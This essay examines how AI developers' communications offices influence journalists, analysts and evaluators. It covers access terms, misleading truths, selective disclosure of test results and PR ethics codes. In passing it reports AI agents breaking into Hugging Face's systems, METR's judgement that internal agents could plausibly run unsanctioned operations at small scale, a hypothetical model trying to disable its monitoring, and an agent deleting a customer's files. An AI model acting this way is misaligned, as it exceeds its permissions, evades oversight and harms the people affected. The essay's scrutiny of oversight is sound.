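# How AI developers' communications offices influence journalists, analysts and outside risk assessors

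## Who speaks for AI developers, and who assesses them from outside?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable AI models, which power chatbots and software agents that carry out long tasks on their own. The public, investors and governments form their beliefs about the risks of these models partly from the companies and partly from outsiders: reporters who cover the industry, analysts who advise buyers and shareholders, and specialist organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. An outside assessment is any judgement of a developer's risks by someone the developer does not employ, whether in a news article, an analyst's note or a test report. Each company's communications office consists of the staff who speak for it to these outsiders and sometimes review what the outsiders publish.

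### What a communications office does

Job advertisements give the most detailed public account of communications work at AI developers. They describe specific tasks and state the aims fairly openly, though what a company wants from its staff may differ from what they do day to day.

Much of the work of communications staff concerns announcements, such as drafting the texts that introduce a new model or research paper. Anthropic's advertisement for a product communications role lists "press releases, talking points, FAQs, blog posts, briefing docs" and help preparing product and research leaders to speak in public. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Research Communications Manager* covers similar duties for safety research, including communications plans for major papers and evaluations. OpenAI wants these launches "grounded in evidence, appropriately scoped" and aligned with its safety, policy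 and communications priorities. Those standards will usually agree, but they may conflict when a result embarrasses the company, and OpenAI does not rank them.

The office also answers the press. In its advertisement for a *Media Relations* post (2025), Anthropic describes a "busy inbound queue" of questions and interview requests, and asks for someone who can build relationships with journalists, analysts and influential commentators and organise the company's response to incidents. It also wants "powerful media narratives that drive business results", so the role almost certainly has a commercial purpose. Larger offices divide this work by subject. Anthropic's *Policy Communications Manager*, for instance, takes questions on security and governance. Its *Communications Manager* for Japan, the company's first communications hire there, also manages the local agencies it pays to help.

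Media monitoring means systematically tracking who writes what about a company, and in what tone. OpenAI has advertised for a manager to follow press coverage and online discussion and summarize them in short briefs for the legal, research, product and leadership teams. A similar advertisement for a safety post, *Media Relations, Safety Communications*, lists "monitoring external narratives" as a duty. Some of this work is now quick to do. In Axios' *The PR team tasked with demystifying generative AI*, Lindsey Held Bolton, then OpenAI's head of public relations, described pasting a batch of articles into ChatGPT and asking for the three main trends.

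Bolton also spoke of "doing a lot behind the scenes with reporters, with third parties" so that they understand the technology. Such briefings may be a phone call before a launch or a longer session with a researcher. Companies also invite guests to their offices to watch demonstrations and meet staff. The least visible task is reviewing other people's texts before publication, which can mean anything from checking a quotation to deciding whether a report may be published.

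OpenAI's senior communications post was empty for most of 2026. Hannah Wong, its chief communications officer, left in January, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, reported that Hazelbaker would start in early December as chief corporate affairs officer, under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI said she would "deepen public understanding of AI and strengthen trust in its mission". During the search, the company had considered putting the job under its chief marketing officer instead. Umoh, in *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge* (2026), quoted Bill Margaritis, who ran communications at FedEx for 15 years and regards a good communications chief as an "early warning system for the enterprise" who sits with management and tells it about trouble. The reporting line matters for outside assessments because a chief with that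 standing can take outside criticism to the people able to act on it, whereas one who works for the marketing department has, at least on paper, a narrower job.

The communications office does not control everything a company's employees say in public. In September 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published an essay predicting that future AI agents would try to escape human control and pay for their own computing, a message few communications offices would choose to emphasize.

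### Journalists, analysts and evaluators

Journalists have the widest audience of the outsiders considered here. Their news reports, investigations and interviews reach ordinary users of AI, as well as legislators and investors who have no time to read technical documents.

Companies want credibility from journalists in return. Steve Dowling, who was OpenAI's first communications hire and earlier led communications at Apple, said, "We need the press more than they need us." Dowling (2026), in *Axios Communicators*, argued that a story gains credibility by passing through an editor whom the company does not pay, and that company-owned podcasts, however useful, cannot supply this. On that view, a communications office that removed journalists' scrutiny would make their coverage less valuable to the company.

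The word "analyst" covers two occupations. Stock analysts work mostly for banks and brokerages and tell investors whether to buy a company's shares. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reports that Rob Oliver of the investment firm Baird began covering Anthropic in the week of 1 December 2026, rating the shares a buy with a price target 13% above the market price. He also called the company a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears", but his job is to produce a rating and a price target, not a risk assessment. Industry analysts write for companies deciding which technology to buy. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, for example, advises corporate buyers and investors to reassess the reliability, security and business value of AI suppliers as Anthropic prepares to sell shares. Neither kind of analyst is employed to measure catastrophic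 risk, though both affect how much money goes to the companies that may create it.

Evaluators test a developer's models or examine its safety practices. They include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit research organisation that studies whether AI systems could carry out substantial tasks, including dangerous ones, without human help. For a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, METR ran the model on software tasks that it had first timed with human workers. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. It then projected OpenAI's rate of progress forward by six months and concluded that development on that trend would pose low risk of producing AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, or AI that can sustain itself and resist shutdown outside its developer's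 control.

Governments have begun to build on such work. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), both the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a 2024 profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology call for independent external assessors under specified conditions, but experts agree on little about how assessors should proceed or what they should disclose. Journalists also rely on evaluators, so the outsiders' conclusions are not independent of one another. If a company persuades an evaluator to soften a finding, the softer version also reaches reporters who quote the evaluator and legislators who read the resulting stories.

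### Why outsiders need the company's consent

Anyone can use a released model and publish the results. The harder questions about risk involve a company's unreleased models, the records of how it trained and monitored them, and the staff who know what went wrong. Outsiders can normally reach these only with the company's permission, which is called "access."

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how much access can add to an outside assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought", the text a model generates as it works through a problem. They also shared non-public information about how they used and supervised AI internally. This gave METR better evidence than public products alone could have for judging whether AI agents inside these companies might start running without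 anyone's knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly could do so on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to stop.

Such access is unusual. Third parties often get only "black-box" access, which lets them send a model questions and read its replies, and even this is at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). It reports that evaluators rarely if ever see training data, a model's internal workings or basic documentation of its training. It says the same of chains of thought, which looks too strong because METR had already read the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its broader point about limited access holds. An investigator would also depend on the developer to explain a serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR's list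 of what an investigator would need included the ability to run every model involved, full transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data.

Outside assessors still depend on the developer even when they have access to a model. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's statements that no one had artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities, that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically, and that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR published a summary of these assurances, so readers can see what it took on OpenAI's word, and added that it had not independently verified them and assumed they were true. A reader who accepts the low-risk conclusion is therefore trusting OpenAI as well as METR.

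*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), drawing on earlier research, reports that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" independent evaluators in their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recounts this promise but still describes independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a few companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that evaluators who hope for future work or grow friendly with the developer's staff may have a reason to soften their findings. It recommends that both sides settle access rights before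 a review begins, so that the developer cannot restrict them after a worrying discovery.

Journalists and analysts depend less on the company. Employees leak, and Bolton called leaks inevitable at a fast-growing company. Victims also keep their own records. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026, Hugging Face published a forensic analysis that counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. But a reporter can't use these sources to question the engineer who trained the model, and a stock analyst can ask executives about their plans only if they take the call.

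### What companies want, and what they can fairly ask

Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share on 18 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* put the company's value at $1.5 trillion and the proceeds at $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. OpenAI does not plan to list its shares before 2027. Anthropic's prospectus listed "adverse media coverage" among the harms that government action against the company could bring, along with worse perceptions among customers, employees and investors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). What officials believe about a model can decide whether the company may sell it. In June, for example, the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos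 5, and the company disabled them for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions.

These interests do not all favour reassurance. Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and lawsuits over harm that its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company that hides a serious risk from investors risks being sued by them later, so its lawyers have reason to disclose what its sales staff would rather not mention. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described both tendencies in a single week. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, while Anthropic told customers that its updated models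 would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often. Axios expected both companies to alternate between optimism and caution as they tried to satisfy both investors and regulators.

Companies also have good reasons to talk to the people who judge them. Outsiders make mistakes, and the company is often best placed to catch them. A week before publishing its 2026 report, METR sent the four companies a draft for information, without asking for approval, and made minor changes for accuracy in response to their comments. Technical work also needs explaining. OpenAI wants its research communications manager to make safety research accessible "without oversimplifying, overstating impact, or creating unnecessary alarm". That is a reasonable standard for writing about risk, but the company has a stake in how much alarm people think necessary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has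 said that if the public misunderstands OpenAI's approach to safety, "we've done a bad job of communicating". That may be so, but some people may understand the approach and still dislike it, which better communication would not fix.

Secrecy is sometimes justified too. Evaluators with deep access may see trade secrets, customers' data or details of a security flaw that attackers could use before anyone fixes it. In its advertisement for a *Communications Lead, Cyber*, OpenAI asks for judgement about confidentiality and "the risks created by imprecise language", and careless wording about cybersecurity can do damage. But a sound reason and a self-interested one often lead to the same request, so outsiders may struggle to tell them apart. A company that asks an evaluator to delete a paragraph about a weakness in its monitoring may be protecting the monitoring, its reputation or both.

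### The terms of the exchange

Companies and outsiders have developed standard arrangements for sharing information before, or instead of, publishing it. Four of them recur in disputes over influence.

- An embargo is an agreement to receive information early and publish nothing before a set time. A company might send a reporter a new model's safety report on Monday on condition that no article appears before the launch on Thursday.
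- A background briefing is a conversation whose content the listener may use without naming the speaker. A reporter who has talked to a company's researcher on these terms might attribute the account to "a person familiar with the tests".
- Redaction is the removal of specific information from a report before publication. In the 2026 exercise, METR let each company strike out or anonymise non-public facts about itself.
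- Editorial control is the power to approve, change or block a text, beyond removing specified secrets. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before it could appear.

An outsider may accept any of these to get information that readers would otherwise never see. Whether doing so changes what outsiders conclude about AI risk is a factual question that is hard to settle, because nobody can read the article or report that the same author would have written without the company's help. When such a change is wrong is a separate question. A company improves the conclusion if it corrects a false figure, but it leaves readers worse informed if it offers access in return for silence about a failed test.

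## When does influencing an assessment become deceiving or distorting?

A communications office can lead outsiders to a wrong conclusion without saying anything false. It can offer facts that suggest more than they prove, keep quiet about a test, or discourage an assessor from publishing what they know. It deceives if it does this in order to cause a false belief. Distortion is broader and includes systematic gaps between an assessment's conclusions and what the full evidence supports, even if nobody intends them. For example, an office distorts coverage if it always sends reporters its most favourable results, even if it does so only because those are the ones with finished charts.

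### Lying, misleading, withholding and pressure

The philosopher Jennifer Saul defines lying in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). Leaving aside jokes, metaphors and slips of the tongue, speakers lie if they say something they believe to be false while taking themselves to be in a "warranting context", a situation in which saying something means guaranteeing that it is true. A company answering a reporter's factual question is surely in such a context.

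A true statement can mislead by leading the listener to infer something false. In January 1998 President Clinton told an interviewer that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The affair had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the sentence true, but many viewers took Clinton to mean that there had never been one. Suppose a reporter asks an AI company whether its model has ever tried to switch off its own monitoring, and a spokesperson replies that the company has seen no such attempt since the model's release. If the model made such attempts only in testing before release, the reply is true, but the reporter will probably write that the model has never tried.

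When the company withholds information, it does not mention the attempts, and the reporter, who has not thought to ask, writes an article without them.

Unlike the other three, pressure can work without changing what the assessor believes. An evaluator may know what went wrong in a test but leave it out of the report because the company has threatened to sue or to end the evaluator's access to future models. The report's readers then form a false belief. Rewards, such as the prospect of future work, can have the same effect as threats, and neither has to be explicit.

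Carelessness matters too, especially in an office that mostly relays what engineers tell it. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, a set of slides for statisticians, Saul (2021) imagines a health official who knows that COVID-19 tests have been in short supply and truthfully announces that confirmed cases are falling, without considering how easily this could mislead people who do not know about the shortage. Saul calls this negligent misleading. An AI company could do the same by announcing fewer safety incidents after a quarter in which it had checked fewer of its models' actions. Saul distinguishes this from misuse by third parties, as when the official explains the shortage but someone edits the explanation out. Even then, Saul thinks experts sometimes have to step in. The political scientist Walter Mebane did so in November 2020, when conspiracy theorists were using his earlier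 work on a statistical test for election fraud. He wrote a paper explaining that the test did not apply to the vote counts they cited.

### How well misleading truths work

Psychologists call the active use of true statements to create a false impression "paltering". *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments on it, all about selling something. In the most realistic one, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial building than for housing, and the sellers asked whether the buyer had commercial plans. Some buyers admitted that they did. Others lied and said they would build housing. The rest paltered by saying, truthfully, that they had only ever developed residential property.

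The misleading but true answer worked about as well as the lie in its effect on sellers' beliefs and prices. Afterwards, 92% of sellers who heard the honest answer believed that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8% of those who heard the misleading answer and 3% of those who heard the lie. The lowest price that sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the honest answer, $46.5 million after the misleading one and $45.2 million after the lie.

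The researchers then told the sellers what the buyers had really planned. On a seven-point scale of honesty, sellers gave the honest buyers 6.0, the palterers 3.0 and the liars 2.3. The difference between palterers and liars was not statistically significant, but with fewer than 30 sellers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. An online version with 155 participants also found no significant difference. Before learning the buyers' plans, sellers had trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally, so the palterers lost trust only because someone exposed them.

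People who mislead others with true statements (palter) rate their own honesty higher than the people they mislead do. In an experiment with 98 pairs who negotiated by online chat, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they misled rated it at 2.8. Of the buyers told to answer honestly, 20% paltered anyway. In a used-car scenario with 550 participants, 71% chose to mislead the customer when the misleading message was true, against 55% when it was a lie, even though the lie gave a better chance of a sale. If communications staff are like these participants, many who would refuse to lie to a reporter will be comfortable misleading one with a true statement.

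Participants judged their own paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question. Those who imagined paltering about a car's engine rated their ethics at 2.7 out of 7 if the customer had asked about the engine, and 3.4 if the customer had asked only about dents. Rogers and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which buyers of a computer with a faulty hard drive never heard about the fault if they asked no direct question. Precise questions from journalists and evaluators therefore make it harder for a company to withhold information, though it can still refuse to answer.

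The same paper includes a survey of 184 executives, of whom 52% admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations and 21% admitted to lying. These figures deserve less weight than the experiments. Francesca Gino co-wrote the paper, and a Harvard inquiry held her responsible for research misconduct in other papers, a finding she disputes. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, where Gino's collaborators account for their data, three of her four co-authors on this paper state that she helped to collect the data for the survey but not for the six experiments, and the fourth did not know.

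Journalists also differ from car buyers and landowners because they are supposed to be suspicious and can check with other sources. But a journalist often has no other source on an unreleased model, and no researcher later reveals the truth.

### Is misleading better than lying?

Most people feel that misleading someone with a true statement is less bad than lying, and philosophers disagree about whether they are right. Sam Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, gives the example of Judith, who finds her brother's cake disgusting and tells him it is the best dessert she has had all week. This is true, because the only other one was a burned experiment. Judith has deceived her brother, yet many of us would feel a little better about this than about telling him the cake was delicious.

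Kant's followers gave the traditional defence of the feeling that misleading is less wrong than lying. They argue that a liar states the falsehood directly, whereas a misled listener infers it, and rational adults are responsible for their own inferences. Saul responds by comparing two mugging victims, one who kept to safe streets and one who walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet showing. The second did more to bring about the crime, but the mugger is no less guilty. A reviewer of Saul's book found the analogy unsettling, because a misled listener has to form the false belief, whereas a mugging victim need not do anything.

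I don't think the reviewer's point helps a company much, even if it is correct about conversations between two people. When a spokesperson misleads a reporter with careful wording, the reporter draws the false inference and passes it on to thousands of readers, who never heard the wording and had no chance to notice what it left out.

Berstler also rejects the Kantian argument but still thinks lying is worse. A language works only because its speakers generally follow a convention of saying what is true. A liar benefits from the convention without doing a fair share to maintain it, while a misleader like Judith follows it. Berstler thinks misleading is usually still wrong, but that there is always an additional reason not to lie. Saul (2012) disagrees, concluding in the abstract of *Just go ahead and lie* that, outside some very special contexts, people who feel they must deceive might as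 well lie. Testimony in court is one of the exceptions. Webber (2023) holds that we should generally treat lying as worse, but also reports Clea Rees's argument that misleading is generally worse. Listeners have to trust both what speakers say and what they imply, and Rees thinks a liar exploits only the first kind of trust while a misleader exploits both.

These arguments all concern how much to blame the speaker, other things being equal. Someone who wants to know whether the public has an accurate picture of AI risk can mostly set them aside, because the experiments suggest that listeners believe much the same thing whether the speaker lies or misleads them with the truth. In practice, the remaining difference is that a follow-up question can expose a misleading truth, since a spokesperson who won't lie must either answer or visibly decline to, but it does little against someone prepared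 to lie again.

### Three clean results out of ten

Selective disclosure means releasing true information chosen because it favours one conclusion. For example, suppose a lab runs ten independent tests on a new model. Each test has a 0.5 probability of giving a troubling result if the model is high-risk, and a 0.1 probability if it is low-risk. Before seeing any results, a sensible reader thinks the two are equally likely. The lab publishes three results, all clean.

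A reader who believes that these were the only tests will reason as follows. Three clean results in a row have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 if the risk is high, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 if it is low. Since the two possibilities started out equal, the probability of high risk is now

0.125 / (0.125 + 0.729) ≈ 0.15.

The reader has gone from 50% to about 15%, and has made no mistake in the arithmetic.

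Now take a reader who knows that the lab ran ten tests and would publish three clean ones whenever it could find them. For this reader the evidence is only that at least three of the ten came out clean. That has a probability of about 0.945 if the risk is high and almost exactly 1 if it is low, so the probability of high risk becomes

0.945 / (0.945 + 1.000) ≈ 0.49.

This reader has learned almost nothing from the three results, because a lab with a dangerous model could have produced them about 95% of the time.

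Every sentence the lab published is true, but the first reader misunderstood how the lab chose the results. The lab could have prevented this by adding one sentence that gave the number of tests and their results. If nine of the ten results were clean, the probability of high risk would be about 2.5%, and if only five were, it would be above 99%. The second reader's estimate remains 49% because both are still possible.

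Selection can also exaggerate danger, which matters if a company, or a critic of one, gains from alarm. Suppose the lab instead published three troubling results from the same ten tests. A reader who thought the lab had run only three tests would put the probability of high risk at about 99%, and one who knew it had picked them from ten would put it at about 93%. This gap is much smaller than in the earlier example because a low-risk model would produce at least three troubling results only about 7% of the time. The difference between the two examples depends on the numbers I have chosen, and if the tests often raised false alarms, publishing only the alarming results would mislead people far more.

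Real tests share methods and blind spots, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent ones, and nobody knows the true probabilities. Neither complication makes it safer to ignore how many tests were run.

### Choosing the test

A company that publishes every result can still influence the conclusion by choosing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of the investigation, but decides what to investigate. That choice can influence the verdict even though the judge knows all this and reasons perfectly.

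Their numbers can be applied to an AI model. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being dangerous, and the public will feel reassured if that probability falls to 50% or below. With no test, the public stays worried. With a perfect test, it is reassured only when the model is safe, which is 30% of the time. The developer can reassure the public more often with a test that always passes a safe model and passes a dangerous one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 models, 30 are safe and pass, 30 are dangerous and pass, and 40 are dangerous and fail. Half of the 60 that pass are dangerous, so a pass lowers the probability of danger to exactly 50%. The public is therefore reassured 60% of the time, although the model is safe only 30% of the time.

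The developer cannot make the test any more lenient. If it passed half of the dangerous models, about 54% of the passing models would be dangerous, and a pass would no longer reassure anyone. The public's average belief that the model is dangerous is still 70%, since it is 50% after a pass, which happens 60% of the time, and 100% after a fail, which happens 40% of the time. The developer gains because people act on a threshold. A pass lowers their belief just enough to reassure them, while a fail makes them certain the model is dangerous, which does the developer no further harm because they were already worried.

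Nobody in the model is deceived, because people who know the test's design and see a pass correctly believe that there is an even chance of danger. But the test doesn't help them either. If a false alarm and a false reassurance are equally bad, the public makes the right call for 70 AI models in 100, the same number as if it had distrusted all of them, with 30 false reassurances in place of 30 false alarms. A public that considered false reassurance worse would accept only a lower chance of danger, which would force the developer to use a stricter test. If people were reassured only when the chance of danger was 10% or below, the developer's best test would pass about one dangerous AI model in 21 and reassure people about 33% of the time.

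Deception becomes possible once the public misunderstands the test's design. If people believe that the test catches nine dangerous models in ten, they will think a model that passes has about a 19% chance of being dangerous, when the chance is really 50%. This is a serious practical worry because few readers can tell a demanding test from an easy one. A developer could make a test easier by giving the model few attempts or poor tools, and then report the result honestly. A developer has similar influence when it decides what an outside investigation will cover, as OpenAI did for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

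### When silence deceives

Some economic theory suggests that it should be hard to fool readers by withholding information. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a seller who can prove a product's quality will usually have to reveal it. Suppose five labs each hold a different verified safety grade from 1, the worst, to 5, and readers know this but not which lab has which grade. If every lab stays silent, readers assume an average grade of 3, so the labs with 4 and 5 publish. The silent labs now average 2, so the lab with 3 publishes. The remaining two average 1.5, so the lab with 2 publishes, and readers can work out that the last lab has a 1.

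A reader who thinks like this will interpret the three clean results differently. If the lab is known to publish every clean result it gets, three published results out of ten mean the other seven were troubling, which puts the probability of high risk above 99.9%.

The argument holds only if readers know that the information exists and the sender has no other reason to keep quiet. For AI companies, often neither condition is met. Suppose half of all labs never ran a certain test, the test is perfectly accurate, and half of all models are dangerous. Labs with good results publish them. The silent labs are then those that ran no test, half of which have dangerous models, and those that got bad results, all of which do. Readers should therefore put the probability that a silent lab's model is dangerous at two-thirds. If a lab with a bad result published it, readers would know its model was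 dangerous, so it stays silent. It can also hide among labs that are silent for legitimate reasons, such as an unfixed security flaw.

It also needs readers who are suspicious enough, and experiments suggest that many are not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information and another had to act on what they learned. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Those who withheld more expected the receivers to be more trusting, and on average they were right. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. This was a laboratory game, not a study of journalists, but the finding about feedback worries me. Readers of AI safety reports seldom find out what a company left out, so they have little chance to learn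 suspicion from experience.

No company can publish everything it knows, and nobody expects it to, so silence is not always deceptive. I think silence deceives when the company knows that its audience believes something false, knows that the audience reasonably expects it would have corrected the belief, and keeps quiet so that the belief will last. A lab that promises to publish all its safety tests and then leaves one out meets these conditions. A lab that says it is withholding its results on cyberattacks does not, because readers can see that something is missing and decide how suspicious to be.

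### What the profession's own codes require

Public relations has ethical codes that, on paper, strictly forbid misleading people, even with true statements. The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) asks its members to be honest and accurate, to check the information they release for a client, and to build trust by "revealing all information needed for responsible decision making". PRSA's *Ethics for an Evolving Profession* lists "lying by omission" as improper, with the example of a practitioner who knowingly withholds financial information and so gives a misleading impression of a company's performance. Another example is a member who publicly declares a client's product safe "without disclosing evidence to the contrary". A lab would fit that description if it announced that its model was safe based on three clean tests and withheld seven troubling ones.

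The code of the British-based Public Relations and Communications Association, updated in September 2025 (PRCA, 2025), bars members from spreading false or misleading information "knowingly or recklessly". "Recklessly" could cover the health official who gave no thought to how people would understand the falling case numbers. Members must also correct factual errors promptly unless a third party or a legal obligation prevents them, an exception that could let a practitioner leave an error uncorrected because the client prefers it. Under the International Public Relations Association's *Code of Conduct* (IPRA, 2011), members should take proper care not to mislead people, even unintentionally.

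IPRA forbids inducements and "improper influence" towards officials, the media "or other stakeholders", which is broad enough to protect an evaluator. PRCA also forbids improper influence on the media, but neither code defines the term. PRSA is more concrete, citing a ski maker's representative who gives a magazine columnist expensive skis in the hope of favourable articles. It also recommends that members encourage journalists who accept free travel, lodging or gifts to disclose them. These examples concern gifts, and nothing comparable covers withdrawing access from someone who has written a critical report, although that is probably the stronger form of pressure in AI.

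All three codes also require members to keep confidences. PRSA's code requires members both to reveal what the public needs for responsible decisions and to protect their client's confidential information. It does not say which duty comes first when both apply to an unpublished safety test. An undated PRSA advisory on disclosure favours openness, calling failure to disclose "in most cases, questionable, improper and often unethical", but it leaves room for exceptions.

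The larger weakness is that the codes bind only members, and a company's communications staff need not join. PRSA has dropped its emphasis on enforcement, though it can still expel members whom a court has convicted or a government agency has sanctioned. PRCA makes compliance a condition of membership and asks members to report serious breaches, and IPRA has disciplinary procedures. I would use the codes mainly as evidence of what the profession considers wrong. A communications office that defends a misleading statement by saying it was literally true is applying a lower standard than its profession's.

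### Four questions for judging a case

Intentions are hard to prove, and distortion does not require bad ones, so it helps to ask questions that an outsider has some chance of answering.

The easiest test is whether a statement is true, but this settles the fewest cases. A false statement needs correcting whatever the motive, and it was almost certainly a lie if the speaker knew it was false. A true statement can still deceive or distort, so it needs further checks.

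Whether selective reporting distorts an assessment depends partly on whether readers can see the selection. They need to know how many tests the company ran, which ones it left out and why, and who designed them. A lab that reports three results and mentions that it ran ten tests has not told readers what they most want to know, but it has kept them from mistakenly lowering their risk estimate to 15%. If a test is lenient, readers also need to know how often a dangerous model would pass it.

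One test is whether the assessor could have said otherwise without penalty. The evidence includes the company's record with earlier critics and the terms of the agreement, such as who may delete text and whether a critical report can end the evaluator's access. The answer is often uncertain, because an assessor may soften a finding to protect the relationship without ever being threatened, and may not fully admit to themselves that they are doing so. A favourable report is much better evidence when the assessor was free to write an unfavourable one.

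Disclosure matters because readers who know that a company paid for a trip, read a draft or struck out a paragraph can allow for that influence, though only roughly. A note that the company "reviewed this report for accuracy" would be equally true if it had corrected a date or removed the main finding, so a useful disclosure specifies what changed and who asked for it. Disclosure also does not remove the pressure on an evaluator, who may tell readers that the company had the right to block publication and still leave out the worst finding.

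## What do companies do with what they learn from monitoring the press?

A communications office has to know what reporters are writing before it can correct them, complain about them or win them over. Anyone can read published articles, and outsiders may even benefit when a company does, since it can learn from its critics. Influence begins when the company acts on what it has read. Companies' responses range from politely requesting a correction to, in one notorious case, obtaining reporters' phone records by fraud.

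### How monitoring works

Monitoring starts with a list of search terms, such as the names of the company, its models, its executives and its rivals, and software gathers the news articles and social media posts that match. Muck Rack, which sells such software to communications teams, also offers human analysts and digests for executives, according to Sacra's *Muck Rack expands beyond PR platform*. Sacra's *Muck Rack folds AI into PR* describes how customers can email an idea to a reporter, see who opened the email and later check which articles appeared.

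The next step is to score each item for tone, usually as positive, neutral or negative. Simple programs count words from fixed lists, and newer ones use a language model. Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files and 40 articles follow, 30 negative and 10 neutral. The company's net tone for the week is minus 75%. The figure would be the same whether the articles were accurate or full of mistakes, so an executive can't use it to decide whether to fix the agent or call the editors. Word counts are especially unreliable for safety stories. "Researchers stop dangerous attack" is good news, but a program might well count two of its four words as negative.

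Communications teams also rank the journalists themselves. They gained a new way to do this in March 2026, when Muck Rack introduced "AI Visibility Badges", which sort journalists and outlets into tiers by how often AI systems cite them in their answers. The company drew on 15 million citations (Ponsford 2026, *Which journalists and news outlets are most cited by AI answer engines?*). Its competitor Cision followed in July with a dashboard. The reasoning behind these tools is that people now ask chatbots about companies, and journalism accounts for 20–30% of the links that AI search engines cite (Pachal 2026, *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR*).

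These rankings favour different journalists from the ones publicists usually court. When Muck Rack compared the journalists whom publicists contact most with those whom AI cites most, only 2% appeared on both lists. AI systems often prefer a specialist at a trade publication to a generalist at a famous newspaper. Most of these figures come from companies that sell the rankings, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. Pachal sees an opportunity for specialist reporters, who may get more calls returned. But a high rank also gives companies more reason to complain about them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run some of the chatbots whose citations determine these ranks, including the ranks of reporters who cover them.

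Finally, someone sends a summary of the results round the company. OpenAI's job advertisement for this work listed product teams and lawyers among the readers, so a summary can reach the product staff who could fix a problem as well as lawyers who could threaten whoever reported it.

Very little is public about how AI companies monitor the press. Job advertisements list duties but do not show whether the companies score individual reporters, how long they keep the records or what the lawyers do with their copy. The cases below are known because a journalist or a target talked about them. Quieter responses, such as not returning a call, probably happen much more often than the public record suggests.

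### Listening and correcting

Sometimes a company reads bad press and changes course. According to Poynter (2013), Michael Bednar, Steven Boivie and Nicholas Prince analysed 40,000 articles about 250 large US companies over five years and found that companies with more negative coverage were more likely to change strategy afterwards. The link was stronger at companies whose boards had more independent directors. Bednar told the Illinois News Bureau that directors with family or business ties to the company were less likely to respond to outside views. Companies in trouble tend to attract bad press and to change strategy anyway, so the articles may not have caused all of these changes.

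A company that thinks an article is wrong can ask for a correction. *Meet the press*, by Call, Emett and colleagues, surveyed 462 financial journalists and interviewed 18. According to Talking Biz News, more than half of those surveyed said that a company's media relations managers contact them after they publish an unfavourable article. That figure covers any contact, from a request to fix a misspelled name to an angry call, and readers benefit when a company gets a factual error corrected.

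In November 2026, Anthropic sought a harder kind of correction from Axios, objecting to what a story implied. On 25 November, Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against "a common view inside Anthropic" that people should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The claim about Anthropic came from Axios's sources, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic's Amodei hits back at Axios and rival CEOs*. Axios's headline used a stronger phrase, "surrendering human free will".

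Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a long public post the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he believed this. Nash quotes much of the reply in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*. Amodei wrote that AI must answer to a legitimate democratic process, and that letting AI govern would be "a terrible idea" even if it governed better. He distinguished letting AI govern from automating particular tasks, such as driving cars or designing drugs, about which he had mixed views.

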